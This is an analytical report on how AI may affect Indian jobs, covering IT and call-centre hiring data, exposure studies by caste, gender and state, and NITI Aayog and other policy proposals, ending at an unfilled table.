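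Nasscom has also argued that such fears are "misplaced" for technology services, though it represents the firms concerned. According to Odisha Bytes' *AI Won’t Replace Indian Tech Services, Will Reinvent & Amplify Them*, its reason is that Indian firms work inside the complicated computer systems of large companies. This argument is reasonable for a team that has maintained a bank's software for ten years, but much weaker for a call centre that answers questions about deliveries.

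India might also gain work from foreign companies that have never outsourced, offsetting some of the losses from customers that leave. In the earlier example, a US company with American agents pays about ₹104 for each minute of conversation. Using AI, with American staff for the remaining 30%, would cut this to about ₹38, but an Indian supplier would charge only ₹16 without AI and could charge about ₹11 with it. As long as people must handle some of the calls, it is cheapest to have them do so in India.

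Reuters reports that business process management, which includes call centres, payroll and data handling, employs 1.65 million people in India. Even if the industry lost every contract, the jobs lost would be less than 1% of the 197 million.

### Will cheaper AI remove the protection of low wages?

If low pay protects Indian workers only because AI is still fairly expensive, the protection may not last. Regular salaries rose by 5.8% for men and 7.2% for women in 2025, while companies keep releasing cheaper AI models. The Indian company Sarvam AI charges $0.80 for a million tokens (the word fragments used to price language models), 82% less than OpenAI charges for one of its smaller models. Ravindran and Srividhya's table already lists basic voice AI at ₹0.4–2 a minute for firms that install and support it themselves. At ₹2 a minute, the Indian employer in the example would save 48%.

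The usual reply is that today's AI prices are artificially low. Gartner (2026), a research company, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, more than many offshore agents cost. It cites more expensive data centres, AI companies' need to start making a profit, and harder problems that use more computing. Clark, in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?*, adds that a large company also pays for the software and controls around the model. Gartner also expects new rules on the right to speak to a person to increase the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. In the Indian example, every extra 10 percentage points of human work adds ₹4,500 a month to the bill.

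The forecast is hard to reconcile with current Indian prices. Three dollars is about ₹280, while six minutes of voice AI at ₹6.50 a minute cost ₹39, so the price of a simple call would have to rise about sevenfold. Part of the increase Gartner forecasts comes from giving AI harder problems, which doesn't protect the job of an agent who resets passwords. The reply is more convincing for complicated calls, where the AI needs more computing and people still have to step in often. For simple calls and text chat, low wages will probably not protect Indian agents for more than a few years.

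The price of language models matters much less for the building labourers and factory workers who probably make up most of the 197 million, because replacing them takes machines, which do not become cheap just because software does. Sewer cleaning is an example. Sending people into manholes to clear blockages by hand has been illegal in India since 2013, and 498 workers died cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026. Chennai's water board has used robots since 2024, and they cleaned more than 5,000 manholes and drains in their first year. But the robots typically cost more up front than human labour, and Ravindran and Srividhya report that few other cities have adopted them consistently, mainly for lack of money and trained operators.

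## What Indian hiring and employment data show so far

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, Indian IT companies are recruiting far fewer people than they did just after the pandemic. But surveys up to 2025 show no fall in the number of Indians working in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of the hiring slowdown AI has caused. Most of the evidence comes from the IT industry, which employs only about 1% of India's workers.

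### Less recruitment, but few layoffs

India's IT industry is still growing, but it is adding fewer jobs. It added 135,000 in the year to March 2026, an increase of a little over 2%, compared with 445,000 in 2021–22, according to Nasscom figures in Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026). Companies now hire about 180,000 new graduates ("freshers") a year, down from roughly 380,000 at the post-pandemic peak.

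The five largest Indian IT services companies (TCS, Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra) added 16,055 employees from April to September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The earlier figure was unusually low because TCS decided in 2025 to lay off nearly 20,000 people.

Headcounts also vary considerably from quarter to quarter. HCLTech lost 3,292 employees between April and June and gained 6,450 in the next three months, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Infosys gained 4,480 between July and September but had only 551 more employees than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

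The growth at these companies seems to consist entirely of new graduates. Over the six months, HCLTech took on about 7,200 freshers, Infosys 8,000 and Wipro 1,000. TCS took on another 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*. That makes about 26,000 freshers at four companies, while all five together grew by only 16,000. Unless many of the freshers left within months, the number of experienced employees must have fallen by about 10,000. (The consultancy UnearthInsight puts the number of freshers much lower, at 12,000 to 13,000 for all five companies, which is hard to reconcile with the companies' own figures.)

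Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the recruitment firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that companies are laying off more people than they hire as replacements, especially among staff with five to twelve years' experience in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering is growing by about 16% a year, but people who lose the older jobs may not have the skills for the new ones.

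Tech layoffs in India are still small relative to the industry. Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026), published in December, puts the number of Indian tech jobs cut or at risk during the year at over 18,000, or about 0.3% of the industry's nearly six million. Gupta (2026), in *IT layoffs*, reported in November that Cognizant, an American IT services company, might cut 12,000 to 15,000 jobs worldwide, most of them in India. Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that a second round of cuts at the software company Oracle could affect up to 3,000 people in India.

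Layoffs are a poor measure of falling demand for IT workers because many leave anyway. TCS, Infosys and HCLTech each report that about 13% of their staff left over the previous year, roughly 150,000 people in total. A company with that much turnover can shrink a team by a tenth in a year without dismissing anyone if it leaves most of the vacancies unfilled.

Figures from recruiters are mixed. In June, Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) reported the fewest open tech jobs in over two years. Business Standard's *IT services hiring demand hits 18-month high in September* (2026) reported that the staffing company Xpheno counted 57,000 openings in IT services that month, the most in 18 months, and that nearly 60% of them were for mid-senior or senior staff.

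In October the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) cited Xpheno data showing a 3% fall in headcount at major IT companies during 2026. This figure doesn't match the companies' own totals, though it may cover only their IT and engineering staff. *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that the ratings company Crisil expects little growth in revenue or headcount this financial year or next.

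### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 people at 620 IT companies in ten cities for *AI and Jobs*, a study from the think tank ICRIER. They approached about 6,500 people between November 2025 and January 2026, and roughly one in ten took part. Interviewers met 72% of the respondents in person and questioned the others online.

Of the respondents, 65% said AI had reduced their company's hiring, 24% said it had increased hiring, and 11% saw no major change. A separate question, which did not mention AI, was about changes in employment over the previous two years. For entry-level staff, 55% of respondents reported a fall and 35% an increase. For mid-level staff, 25% reported a fall and 42% an increase. Senior employment had stayed the same at 82% of companies.

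OpenAI supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with two OpenAI employees in January 2025. The researchers also thank other OpenAI staff, including one who had an advisory role, and label many of the charts "ICRIER-OpenAI survey". They don't say whether the support included money. ICRIER's policy is to refuse corporate funding with a mandate that doesn't fit its research agenda. Still, OpenAI benefits from the conclusion in the study's subtitle, *This Time Is No Different*. The researchers published the questionnaire and the raw answers, which are less reassuring than the subtitle.

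Mishra and colleagues describe the slowdown in hiring as modest, but their survey can't establish this. They asked about the direction of change but not its size, so a company that hired one fewer person counts the same as one that halved its hiring. They also gave each response equal weight, although 17% of the companies had fewer than 100 employees and 14% had more than 10,000. Among companies with revenue of at least ₹5 billion, 67% reported less hiring and 18% reported more. The industry's total hiring may therefore have slowed more than the average response suggests.

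The claim that total IT employment has kept growing comes from the PLFS. Mishra and colleagues use it to calculate that employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. These data end about a year and a half before the survey interviews. The increase of 1.4 million also looks too large. Even if the industry had added 445,000 jobs in each of the two years, as it did in the 2021–22 boom, it would have grown by only 890,000. The PLFS sample contains few people from any one small industry, so this estimate could easily be off by several hundred thousand.

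Managers who blame AI for slower hiring may also be overlooking weak demand. Revenue growth at listed IT companies fell to single digits in 2023–24 and 2024–25, after double-digit growth during the pandemic. Gaurav Vasu, who runs UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that headcount is still growing roughly in line with revenue. If AI were already replacing many workers, headcount would probably grow more slowly than revenue. Mishra and colleagues also found in the accounts of nearly 750 IT companies that pay rose from 37% of revenue in 2020–21 to 49% in 2024–25. Large-scale replacement would normally have reduced that share.

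However, some of the "weak demand" may be an effect of AI, because many Indian IT companies charge by the number of people and hours on a project. If AI halves the time needed to write a program, the client pays for fewer hours, and the IT company's revenue and headcount both fall. Sudhir Singh, chief executive of the IT company Coforge, told Business Standard that clients used to ask how many people a supplier could provide, and now ask how many they still need.

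One way to separate AI from a general slump is to compare companies that do different kinds of work. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) does this for 13 listed Indian IT companies over the financial years 2010 to 2025. Its author gave each company an exposure score by averaging the occupation scores of Eloundou and colleagues across its lines of business. In simplified form, the model for company i in year t is

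net hiring(i,t) = company effect(i) + year effect(t) + β × exposure(i) × after-2022(t)

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes anything that affected all of them equally, such as the pandemic. β then measures whether more exposed companies slowed their hiring more than others after language models arrived.

Before any adjustment, annual workforce growth fell from 8.3% to 3.1% at highly exposed companies but stayed near 7.7% at companies that mostly do engineering research and development, which is less exposed. The full model gives a β of only −0.004 for each standard deviation of exposure, or about 400 fewer net hires a year at a company with 100,000 employees. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Using only the better-quality data gives −0.039, or about 3,900 fewer net hires, which is statistically significant.

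Two estimates from the same study differ tenfold, which is a reason to doubt the sample. The 180 yearly observations contain much less information than their number suggests, because the study compares only 13 companies with different exposure scores. The loss of one large contract could change the result. Some of the headcounts are estimates, and standard errors are often too small with so few companies. The exposed companies may also have different customers from the engineering firms, so a fall in those customers' spending could look like an effect of AI.

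The study does give some reason to think AI has slowed hiring, especially as it finds no similar effect after an earlier wave of AI and cloud computing in 2015–16. It presents the full results, slower hiring and higher revenue per employee (also an imprecise estimate), as a sign that AI is helping workers more than displacing them. I would expect the same pattern if companies were gradually using software instead of hiring replacements for people who leave, so the results don't settle that question.

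Earlier job adverts give stronger evidence that AI can reduce hiring. In *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues studied vacancies on India's largest jobs website, where demand for AI skills in services had grown almost exponentially since 2016. They compared establishments with more and less exposure to new AI inventions. Establishments whose exposure led them to seek more AI skills then posted fewer other vacancies and offered lower pay. The effects were strongest for managers and professionals, and for non-routine work involving analysis or communication.

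Most of those adverts were for people to build or run earlier kinds of AI, before chatbots were widely available. The largest companies and high-tech clusters accounted for most of the growth, so the result may not apply to a small firm that buys an AI subscription today. It still shows that AI can affect hiring well before it affects the number of people in work.

### Which occupations are growing?

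Mishra and colleagues found that demand was growing fastest in the occupations that respondents considered most exposed to AI. Respondents rated the exposure of 14 occupations from 1 to 5. Statisticians and mathematicians scored highest at 3.86, followed by application developers at 3.39, and human resources staff scored lowest at 2.34. Occupations rated one point higher for exposure scored about 0.32 higher for demand.

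The demand scale may overstate growth. "Increased a lot" counts as 1.5, "increased a little" as 0.5 and "decreased" as −1, however large the decrease. An occupation would still have a positive score if half of the companies reported a fall in demand, 20% a small rise and 30% a large rise. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may be using AI where demand was already growing fastest, which would produce the same relationship.

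Clerks and secretaries also received unusually low exposure ratings, below 3, although the ILO index ranks clerical jobs as the most exposed. Respondents may have been thinking of where their own companies use AI most, which in an IT company is software. When the researchers asked which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents named data entry, clerical and back-office work 227 times, more than twice as often as manual software testing (105) or entry-level programming (95).

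The survey results also suggest why programmers may fare better than clerks. Divisions that earn a company's revenue, such as software development, had shrunk less than marketing, finance, legal and client services. This is probably because customers can order more software when it gets cheaper, while cheaper invoicing doesn't bring in new orders. Respondents described 1,928 cases of a division affected by AI. In 38% of these, a smaller team produced more, and in 11%, a larger team produced less.

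ICPP used the PLFS to compare employment by occupation across the whole economy in 2018–19 and 2025. India added about 104 million jobs over the period. About 40 million of these were in farming, nearly all of them self-employment. Outside farming, wage work grew by 38 million jobs and self-employment by 24 million.

Wage work outside farming grew most at the bottom of the skill range, much less at the top and hardly at all in the middle. At the bottom, employers added 14.8 million mining and construction labourers and 4.7 million cleaners, helpers and food-preparation assistants. At the top, they added 2.7 million business, finance and sales professionals and 2.4 million software, database and network professionals.

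ICPP found a similar pattern when it ranked 70 occupation groups by AI exposure, using both the Felten and Eloundou scores. The share of the working-age population employed in the least exposed fifth rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the index. The share in the most exposed fifth rose by 0.6 points, or at least 5 million people, while the share in moderately exposed occupations barely rose.

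Even in the jobs that people most expect AI to take over, India had more workers in 2025 than in 2018–19. ICPP counts about 740,000 more keyboard operators (a group that includes data-entry clerks and typists) and 1.7 to 1.8 million more office clerks and clerical support workers.

This is the broadest evidence available, but it isn't a test of generative AI's effect. More than half of the period came before ChatGPT, and comparing only the first and last years can't show a slowdown after 2022. A rise of a million data-entry clerks up to 2022 followed by a fall of 260,000 would give the same result. Median real wages rose by 22.6% for professionals but fell by about 20% for technicians and associate professionals. ICPP suggests AI and other technology as a possible reason for the fall, though a larger supply of qualified people could also explain it.

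The PLFS switched to a new occupation classification in 2021–22, which adds some uncertainty. ICPP had to build its own table to match the old codes to the new ones. The number of self-employed managers then fell by about 18 million, while the number of self-employed service and sales workers rose by a similar amount. Most of those "managers" were probably small shopkeepers whom the survey now puts in a different category. ICPP bases its exposure results only on wage workers, which avoids much of this problem but leaves out more than a third of workers outside farming.

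### Why unemployment figures reveal so little

Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, examined whether AI affected national unemployment in 133 countries from 2010 to 2024. They calculated each country's exposure to AI from its mix of occupations in 2010, then checked whether unemployment changed differently in more exposed countries after 2018, when earlier AI tools were spreading, and again after chatbots arrived in 2022.

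After 2018, a country with exposure one standard deviation higher had an unemployment rate about 0.6 percentage points lower. This is not evidence that AI reduced unemployment, because unemployment was already falling faster in the more exposed countries between 2014–16 and 2017–19. These are mostly richer countries, and many were still recovering from the financial crisis then.

For the period after 2022, the researchers found no statistically significant effect in any of six versions of the analysis. The main estimate points to slightly higher unemployment in more exposed countries, but its 95% confidence interval, converted to standard deviations, runs from a fall of about 0.3 percentage points to a rise of about 0.9. In a labour force the size of India's, 0.9 points would be about five million people, so the results are consistent with a large effect as well as with none.

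To reduce bias, the researchers used only the part of post-2022 exposure they could predict from an index of how ready each government is for AI. This works only if readiness affects unemployment through AI alone. That assumption is doubtful, because governments that score well on the index probably also have better schools and employment services.

The unemployment rate is an especially weak measure in India, where few people can afford to be without work for long. A call-centre agent who loses a job and starts delivering food, or goes home to help on the family farm, still counts as employed. The rate could stay near 3% while many people moved into worse jobs.

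### Why the results differ

Each study measures something different, and each can miss changes that another would pick up.

| Study | What it measures | Who is included | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Managers' answers about hiring and demand | 620 IT companies | The size of any change |
| *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* | Yearly headcounts | 13 listed IT companies | Changes between occupations within a company |
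| Copestake and colleagues | Online job adverts | Service-sector establishments that advertise online | Existing workers and jobs filled without an advert |
| ICPP | People in each occupation | Wage workers outside farming, for the exposure results | A slowdown that began after 2022 |
| Paul and colleagues | National unemployment rates | 133 countries | People who move to worse jobs |

The findings differ most on skilled professionals. Mishra and colleagues report rising demand for analysts and developers, whereas Copestake and colleagues found that AI reduced vacancies most for professionals and managers. Both could be right, because a company may hire more analysts than last year but fewer than it would have hired without AI. Only a comparison between establishments can detect this. The two studies also count differently. If a company replaces an advertisement for an analyst with one for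 an analyst with machine-learning skills, Copestake and colleagues record one fewer non-AI vacancy, while a manager in the ICRIER survey would probably see no change in demand for analysts.

The evidence on mid-level staff also conflicts. More companies in the ICRIER survey reported an increase than a decrease, but the largest companies seem to have lost experienced employees in 2026. The survey consists mostly of smaller companies. It covers the two years to late 2025, so the situation may have changed since. The largest companies also do much of the routine maintenance and testing that AI now handles well.

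### What the data imply for the 11.4%

If the Great Lakes study's 11.4% is a share of all workers, it is about 64 to 71 million people, more than ten times the IT industry's workforce. Most of them work outside IT, so even a collapse in IT hiring would be little evidence about their jobs.

Respondents to the ICRIER survey saw routine clerical work disappearing while demand for programmers grew, although AI can do much of both jobs. This favours counting a job as at risk only if it is both exposed and routine-heavy, as the Great Lakes researchers seem to have done for the estimate, rather than counting every exposed job. The job adverts are evidence against that rule, because the largest effects were on non-routine professional work, which it would leave out.

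ICPP's figures suggest that AI substitution had not reduced the number of clerks by 2025. Clerks are among the workers most likely to belong to the 11.4%, so any large effect should have reached them early. The figures are compatible with a high future risk, but not with AI having already removed a large share of these jobs.

The slowdown at exposed IT companies shows how job losses could build up without many layoffs. If the 64 million workers were all employees, 4% of them left their jobs each year, and employers filled only half of the vacancies, there would be nearly 12 million fewer jobs after ten years without any dismissals. The people affected would mostly be first-time job seekers.

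The early stages of such a change would barely affect the national unemployment rate. If 1% of the 64 million lost their jobs and found no other work, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. A better test would be to track the at-risk occupations in each year's PLFS from 2022 onwards and compare them with similar occupations that AI cannot easily do. A fall in recruitment should appear first among workers in their early twenties, so they deserve particular attention.

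## Which workers and states are most exposed, and what help is planned

Graduates, city workers and workers in the richer states are the most exposed to AI in India. People with little schooling do most of the routine manual work, so a plan that suits one group may do little for the other.

### States

Pudhari News advertises results for individual states, but searches found no state figures from the Great Lakes study. The best substitute is a ranking by ICPP, which left out farming and averaged the exposure scores of each state's occupations, weighted by the number of workers in each. It places Maharashtra, Karnataka, Telangana, Goa and Kerala among the most exposed states, and Bihar, Jharkhand, Chhattisgarh and Uttar Pradesh among the least.

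A ranking by routine-heavy work could look quite different. The table below applies the scores and cut-offs from the earlier six-occupation example to three invented states.

| Share of workers | Farm state | Factory state | Office state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Building labourers | 18% | 15% | 10% |
| Tailors | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Shop workers | 11% | 12% | 25% |
| Clerks | 2% | 3% | 10% |
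| Teachers | 4% | 5% | 15% |
| **Routine-heavy jobs** | 36% | 60% | 50% |
| **Jobs exposed to AI** | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| **Both** | 13% | 15% | 35% |

The factory state has the most routine-heavy jobs because of its tailors. But language models can't sew, so the share of its jobs that are both routine-heavy and exposed to AI is barely higher than the farm state's. The office state has more than twice as many of these jobs as the factory state.

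Leaving out farmers, as ICPP does, can also change how states rank. Exposed jobs make up 43% of non-farm work in the farm state (17 ÷ 40) but 31% in the factory state (20 ÷ 65). Bihar ranks low even without its farmers, so its other jobs must be less exposed than those elsewhere, probably because many are in construction.

A full comparison of two real states would repeat the national count using each state's workers in the PLFS. The Great Lakes white paper's exposure rates of 48.3% for urban workers and 15.0% for rural workers allow a rougher one. In the 2011 census, 45.2% of people in Maharashtra and 11.3% of people in Bihar lived in towns and cities. If workers in each state are divided in the same way, the exposed shares are:

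Maharashtra: 0.452 × 48.3% + 0.548 × 15.0% = 30%

Bihar: 0.113 × 48.3% + 0.887 × 15.0% = 19%

The same method puts workers whom AI could assist at 9.5% in Maharashtra and 5.6% in Bihar.

The figure for Maharashtra may be slightly too high, because rural Indians are more likely to work than urban ones. If only 40% of its workers are urban, the exposed share falls to 28%. A larger error in the opposite direction probably comes from assuming that Mumbai, with its banks and head offices, has the same mix of jobs as Patna, so the real difference between the states is likely to be wider than 11 percentage points.

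Migration makes state figures harder to interpret. A man from Bihar who keeps stock records in a Mumbai warehouse is counted in Maharashtra's exposure, although his parents in Bihar may live on the money he sends home. New jobs may be even more unevenly spread than the risk. Gupta and Singh estimate that more than 70% of the jobs AI creates in India are in the largest cities.

### Caste and access to office work

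Scheduled Castes (SC) are castes once treated as "untouchable", and Scheduled Tribes (ST) are mostly indigenous communities. Both have reserved shares of government jobs and college places. *The Privilege of Exposure* compares the exposure of SC and ST graduates with that of upper-caste graduates, using data on about 83,000 employed graduates from the 2025 PLFS.

Among graduates in the same district, after adjusting for age and sex, SC graduates were 0.24 to 0.27 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste graduates, depending on the index. The gap was 0.31 to 0.37 for ST graduates and about 0.14 for graduates from the Other Backward Classes, a large and varied group of disadvantaged castes. On the ILO index, the average graduate is about 0.88 standard deviations more exposed than the average worker, so the SC gap is a little over a quarter as large.

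Part of the reason is that many SC and ST graduates don't have graduate jobs. About 25% of SC graduates and 32% of ST graduates work in farming or elementary occupations such as construction labour, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. These workers face little risk from chatbots only because they don't have the office jobs they studied for.

This accounts for about half of the adjusted ST gap but only a sixth of the SC gap. Much of the rest comes from differences between office and professional jobs. Software developers make up 5.3% of upper-caste graduates and 2.1% of SC graduates, and finance professionals make up 3.4% and 1.9%. Managers are 9.4% of upper-caste graduates, while no managerial occupation is among the 12 largest for SC graduates. Teaching employs about 11% of each group, so it doesn't explain the difference.

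The comparison also covers only graduates, so it doesn't capture earlier exclusion from college. SC workers are 20.4% of everyone employed but only 12.4% of employed graduates. For ST workers the shares are 10.9% and 4.5%. People who never reached college are also much less likely to have exposed work. On the ILO index, the two most exposed gradients account for 16.6% of graduate employment but only about 3.8% of all Indian employment, which is close to the World Bank's average for developing countries.

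Exposed jobs tend to pay well. Among salaried graduates, an occupation one standard deviation higher on the AIOE pays about 22% more, after the same kinds of adjustment. At that rate, SC graduates' lower exposure would correspond to about 5% lower pay, and ST graduates' to about 7%. On the ILO index, by contrast, pay rises with exposure over most of the scale but falls near the top, where the most automatable clerical jobs are.

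*The Privilege of Exposure* concludes that AI will probably widen the caste pay gap among graduates. That follows if AI makes well-paid analysts and managers more productive and they keep some of the gain. If AI mainly replaces them, upper-caste graduates have more to lose and the gap could narrow. The wage data can't show which will happen, because exposed occupations already paid well before language models existed.

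The SC gap is largest among graduates aged 15 to 30, at 0.28 standard deviations, and falls to 0.19 among those over 45, so it isn't simply left over from an older generation. But one year's data can't show whether today's young graduates will catch up. Some may be doing manual work while they prepare for government exams, for example.

The gap is about 0.14 for both groups in the public sector, but elsewhere it is 0.27 for Scheduled Caste (SC) graduates and 0.44 for Scheduled Tribe (ST) graduates. Job reservations probably narrow the gap in the public sector, because they apply to government posts but generally not to private firms. However, public-sector jobs also tend to be less exposed to AI, so SC and ST graduates are closest to equality in the jobs that AI may improve least.

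The two groups of workers counted in the headlines probably differ in caste makeup as well. Among graduates, SC and ST workers hold nearly half of construction labouring jobs but less than a tenth of software jobs. If the same pattern holds for workers without degrees, SC and ST workers are over-represented among the 197 million in routine-heavy jobs and under-represented among the 46 million who could benefit.

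### Women

Whether women are more exposed than men depends on which women a study includes. ICPP finds that, outside farming, women's average exposure score is 35% higher than men's on Felten's index and 15% higher on Eloundou's. The direction of this result matters more than its size, because percentages depend on where a scale puts zero, and the zero on Felten's index is arbitrary.

*The Privilege of Exposure* finds that, on the ILO index, upper-caste women with degrees are about 0.21 standard deviations less exposed than upper-caste men with degrees. Many women graduates work in teaching or health care, which score low on every index in the study. Men without degrees hold many of the construction and driving jobs that lower men's average in ICPP's data, so the study's result and ICPP's can both be right. Across the whole workforce, women may well be less exposed than men, because most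 working women in India are in farming.

Caste and gender do not seem to compound each other here. The SC gap is 0.17 standard deviations among women and 0.26 among men.

Women in jobs with low exposure, like SC and ST graduates, may benefit less from AI. A nurse is fairly safe from substitution but may gain less than a finance analyst. Gupta and Singh report that women hold only 22% of India's AI jobs. ICPP recommends safer streets, better transport and childcare so that women can move from unpaid family work into paid jobs outside farming. Those measures would probably reach more women than AI courses, but they would not help a typist whose work is taken over by new software.

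### Entry-level workers

In ICPP's data, workers aged 24 to 35 are only 5% to 9% more exposed than the working-age population. But a trainee and a manager with the same occupation code get the same score, even though the trainee usually does more of the routine work.

NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap gives the example of a junior software tester in Pune. AI can do most of her work, which is to design test cases, run them and manage the data. AI can only assist with testers' other tasks, analysing what the client needs and tracking defects, but junior testers rarely get to do these. A score for the whole occupation could therefore make it look fairly safe even as her own job disappears.

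Consultants at BCG, who worked on the roadmap, observed more than 35 client pilots and found productivity gains of 15–25% in coding, testing and documentation. Gains were no more than 10% in the early and late stages, such as setting requirements and deploying the program. With a 25% gain, a team can do the same work with a fifth fewer people, and many of the people who write routine code and tests are juniors.

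*AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (webindia123, 2026) reports that, according to the IIT Madras white paper, AI can change what a beginner does even when the job survives. *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘* (Deshmukh, 2026), a Japanese-language blog post based on coverage in The Hindu, explains that junior jobs have also served as apprenticeships. People who reset passwords, checked simple contracts or wrote routine code gradually acquired the judgement that senior jobs need. If AI does this work, it isn't clear how beginners will acquire that judgement.

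One answer is to have juniors supervise AI and correct its mistakes, but this may be difficult for someone who has never done the task. A contract reviewer, for example, has to know what a bad clause looks like to notice that the software missed one. NITI Aayog, however, expects juniors to progress faster once AI handles the basics. The white paper leaves open whether companies will redesign junior jobs or just hire fewer people. More than half of the respondents in ICRIER's survey reported falling entry-level employment.

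A company that hires fewer graduates saves money immediately but may run short of experienced staff later. Suppose one in three recruits becomes a senior engineer after six years. A company that hires 150 graduates a year instead of 300 will eventually gain 50 senior engineers a year instead of 100. It can't hire the rest from competitors if they have all made the same cut. This is an argument for publicly funding on-the-job training, because no single company gets the full benefit of the people it trains.

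### NITI Aayog's case for speed

NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap, published in October 2025, covers technology and customer service. Its headline forecast is that the technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or create up to 4 million. BCG and Nasscom were partners on the roadmap, and the expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra and the call-centre company Teleperformance. These executives know the industry well, but their companies would also benefit from publicly funded training.

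| Jobs (millions) | 2023 | 2031, low path | 2031, high path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 | 6 | 10 |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Both | 9.5–10.5 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

These figures don't add up to a gain of 4 million. Technology would gain 2 to 2.5 million jobs on the high path, and the two sectors together would gain 2.6 to 3.6 million. The number may come from the difference between the high and low forecasts for technology, which is 4 million. If customer service is included, the possible loss is also larger than 1.5 million, at 1.7 to 2.7 million.

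The technology forecast depends largely on two growth rates. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow by 3–9% a year and the price clients pay per full-time employee to rise by 5–8%. The number of jobs grows only if the industry grows faster than that price. Starting from 7.75 million jobs, the best combination (9% and 5%) would lead to about 10.5 million after eight years, and the worst (3% and 8%) to about 5.3 million. If the number of jobs grew by 2% a year, close to the industry's recent rate, it would reach about 9.1 million, which is nearer the best case than the worst.

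NITI Aayog argues that the outcome depends on India's choices, and that delay would cause irreversible job losses. It proposes an India AI Talent Mission to bring scattered training programmes together. The mission would teach AI in schools and universities, retrain current workers and attract specialists from abroad. According to the roadmap, India has only half the AI specialists that employers want and produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year.

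But training can influence only part of the forecast. The roadmap also attributes possible losses to competition from foreign AI companies and to geopolitical instability, and some of the gains to translation and accent software that makes it easier to move calls to India. It doesn't separate the effects of the proposed mission from those of these other causes. Enrolment is also a poor measure of success. An earlier programme run with Microsoft signed up 1.86 million undergraduates for virtual internships, but few finished.

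In November 2025, after the roadmap, the central government issued AI governance guidelines that include accountability and a "people first" principle. Tamil Nadu's 2026 budget gave nearly ₹4 billion to the state department for AI, information technology and digital services, according to Ravindran and Srividhya. They also describe a partnership between IIT Madras and a state agency to build cheap AI tools for small manufacturers. The money and tools may help firms adopt AI, but neither is a retraining programme for people who lose their jobs. The national IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of more than ₹100 billion for computing, data and start-ups, began before the roadmap.

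The second roadmap, on inclusive development, is for informal workers. In it, NITI Aayog proposes a national mission called Digital ShramSetu, which would use AI, blockchain (a shared digital record that is hard to alter) and immersive learning to give these workers skills and access to services. The mission is modelled on Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, and UPI, its instant payment system.

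UPI spread partly because it was free to use and solved a problem that shopkeepers already had. Getting workers to use a training app and benefit from it is harder. A tailor might use one to find customers or learn a new pattern, but an hour of training costs an hour's earnings, and better skills don't help much if a factory can sell a similar blouse for half the price.

### The case for caution

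Gupta and Singh argue in their eGrow Foundation paper that protecting workers should come first. India has no unemployment insurance on a meaningful scale, so a data-entry operator in Pune who loses a job may have no income while looking for another. The e-Shram register makes informal workers visible to the government, they say, but registration doesn't replace lost wages.

Gupta and Singh propose higher taxes on AI profits, compulsory contributions from firms that automate, and income support for displaced workers. The contributions would pay for retraining and social protection. They want India to encourage AI that strengthens ordinary households, such as tools that advise small farmers. Where AI concentrates the gains among a few people, they would accept a deliberate slowdown until protections exist. They cite handloom weaving in Varanasi as a case where the government should decide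 whether and how quickly automation goes ahead, because weaving also supports a community and a craft tradition.

Their argument about the missing safety net is strong and doesn't depend on any particular estimate of job losses. Their warning of a collapse in consumer demand is weaker. They suggest that 30% of about 150 million vulnerable workers, or 45 million people, could each lose 15% of their income over a decade. The combined loss would equal 6.75 million full incomes. Even if these workers earned average pay, that would be only about 1.2% of the earnings of a workforce of 560 million. Many families would suffer, but national spending would probably not collapse.

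Some of the 2026 estimate's projections for households seem too pessimistic. One is that household robots will cut the incomes of urban domestic workers by 15–20%. These workers earn ₹6,000 to ₹15,000 a month, so to replace them a robot would have to be very cheap and able to cook and clean in a small flat.

A charge on firms that automate would be hard to enforce. A company that automates a six-person call centre is easy to identify, but one that leaves vacancies unfilled for five years can blame weak demand. If general taxation funded the help instead, the government wouldn't have to prove why each job disappeared.

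Slowing AI adoption would work better in some industries than in others. India could restrict automation in bank branches or government offices, where Indian rules apply to the employer, but it could not stop an American insurer from using AI at home instead of an outsourcing firm in Bengaluru. NITI Aayog's case for speed is more convincing for work done for foreign clients, because slow adoption could lose the contract as well as the jobs. Domestic office work is in less danger of being lost to another country, and there is more time to build protections for its workers.

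Neither income support nor the advice of Ravindran and Srividhya requires a decision about speed. They want India to encourage affordable AI tools while preparing routes into new jobs, such as retraining sanitation workers to operate sewer robots. Deshmukh reports their warning that existing surveys don't show whether such jobs are stable or paid by the piece.

### Whom the plans would reach

The groups in the table come from the earlier reconstruction of the Great Lakes study, so their sizes are approximate.

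| Group | NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap | Digital ShramSetu | Gupta and Singh's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
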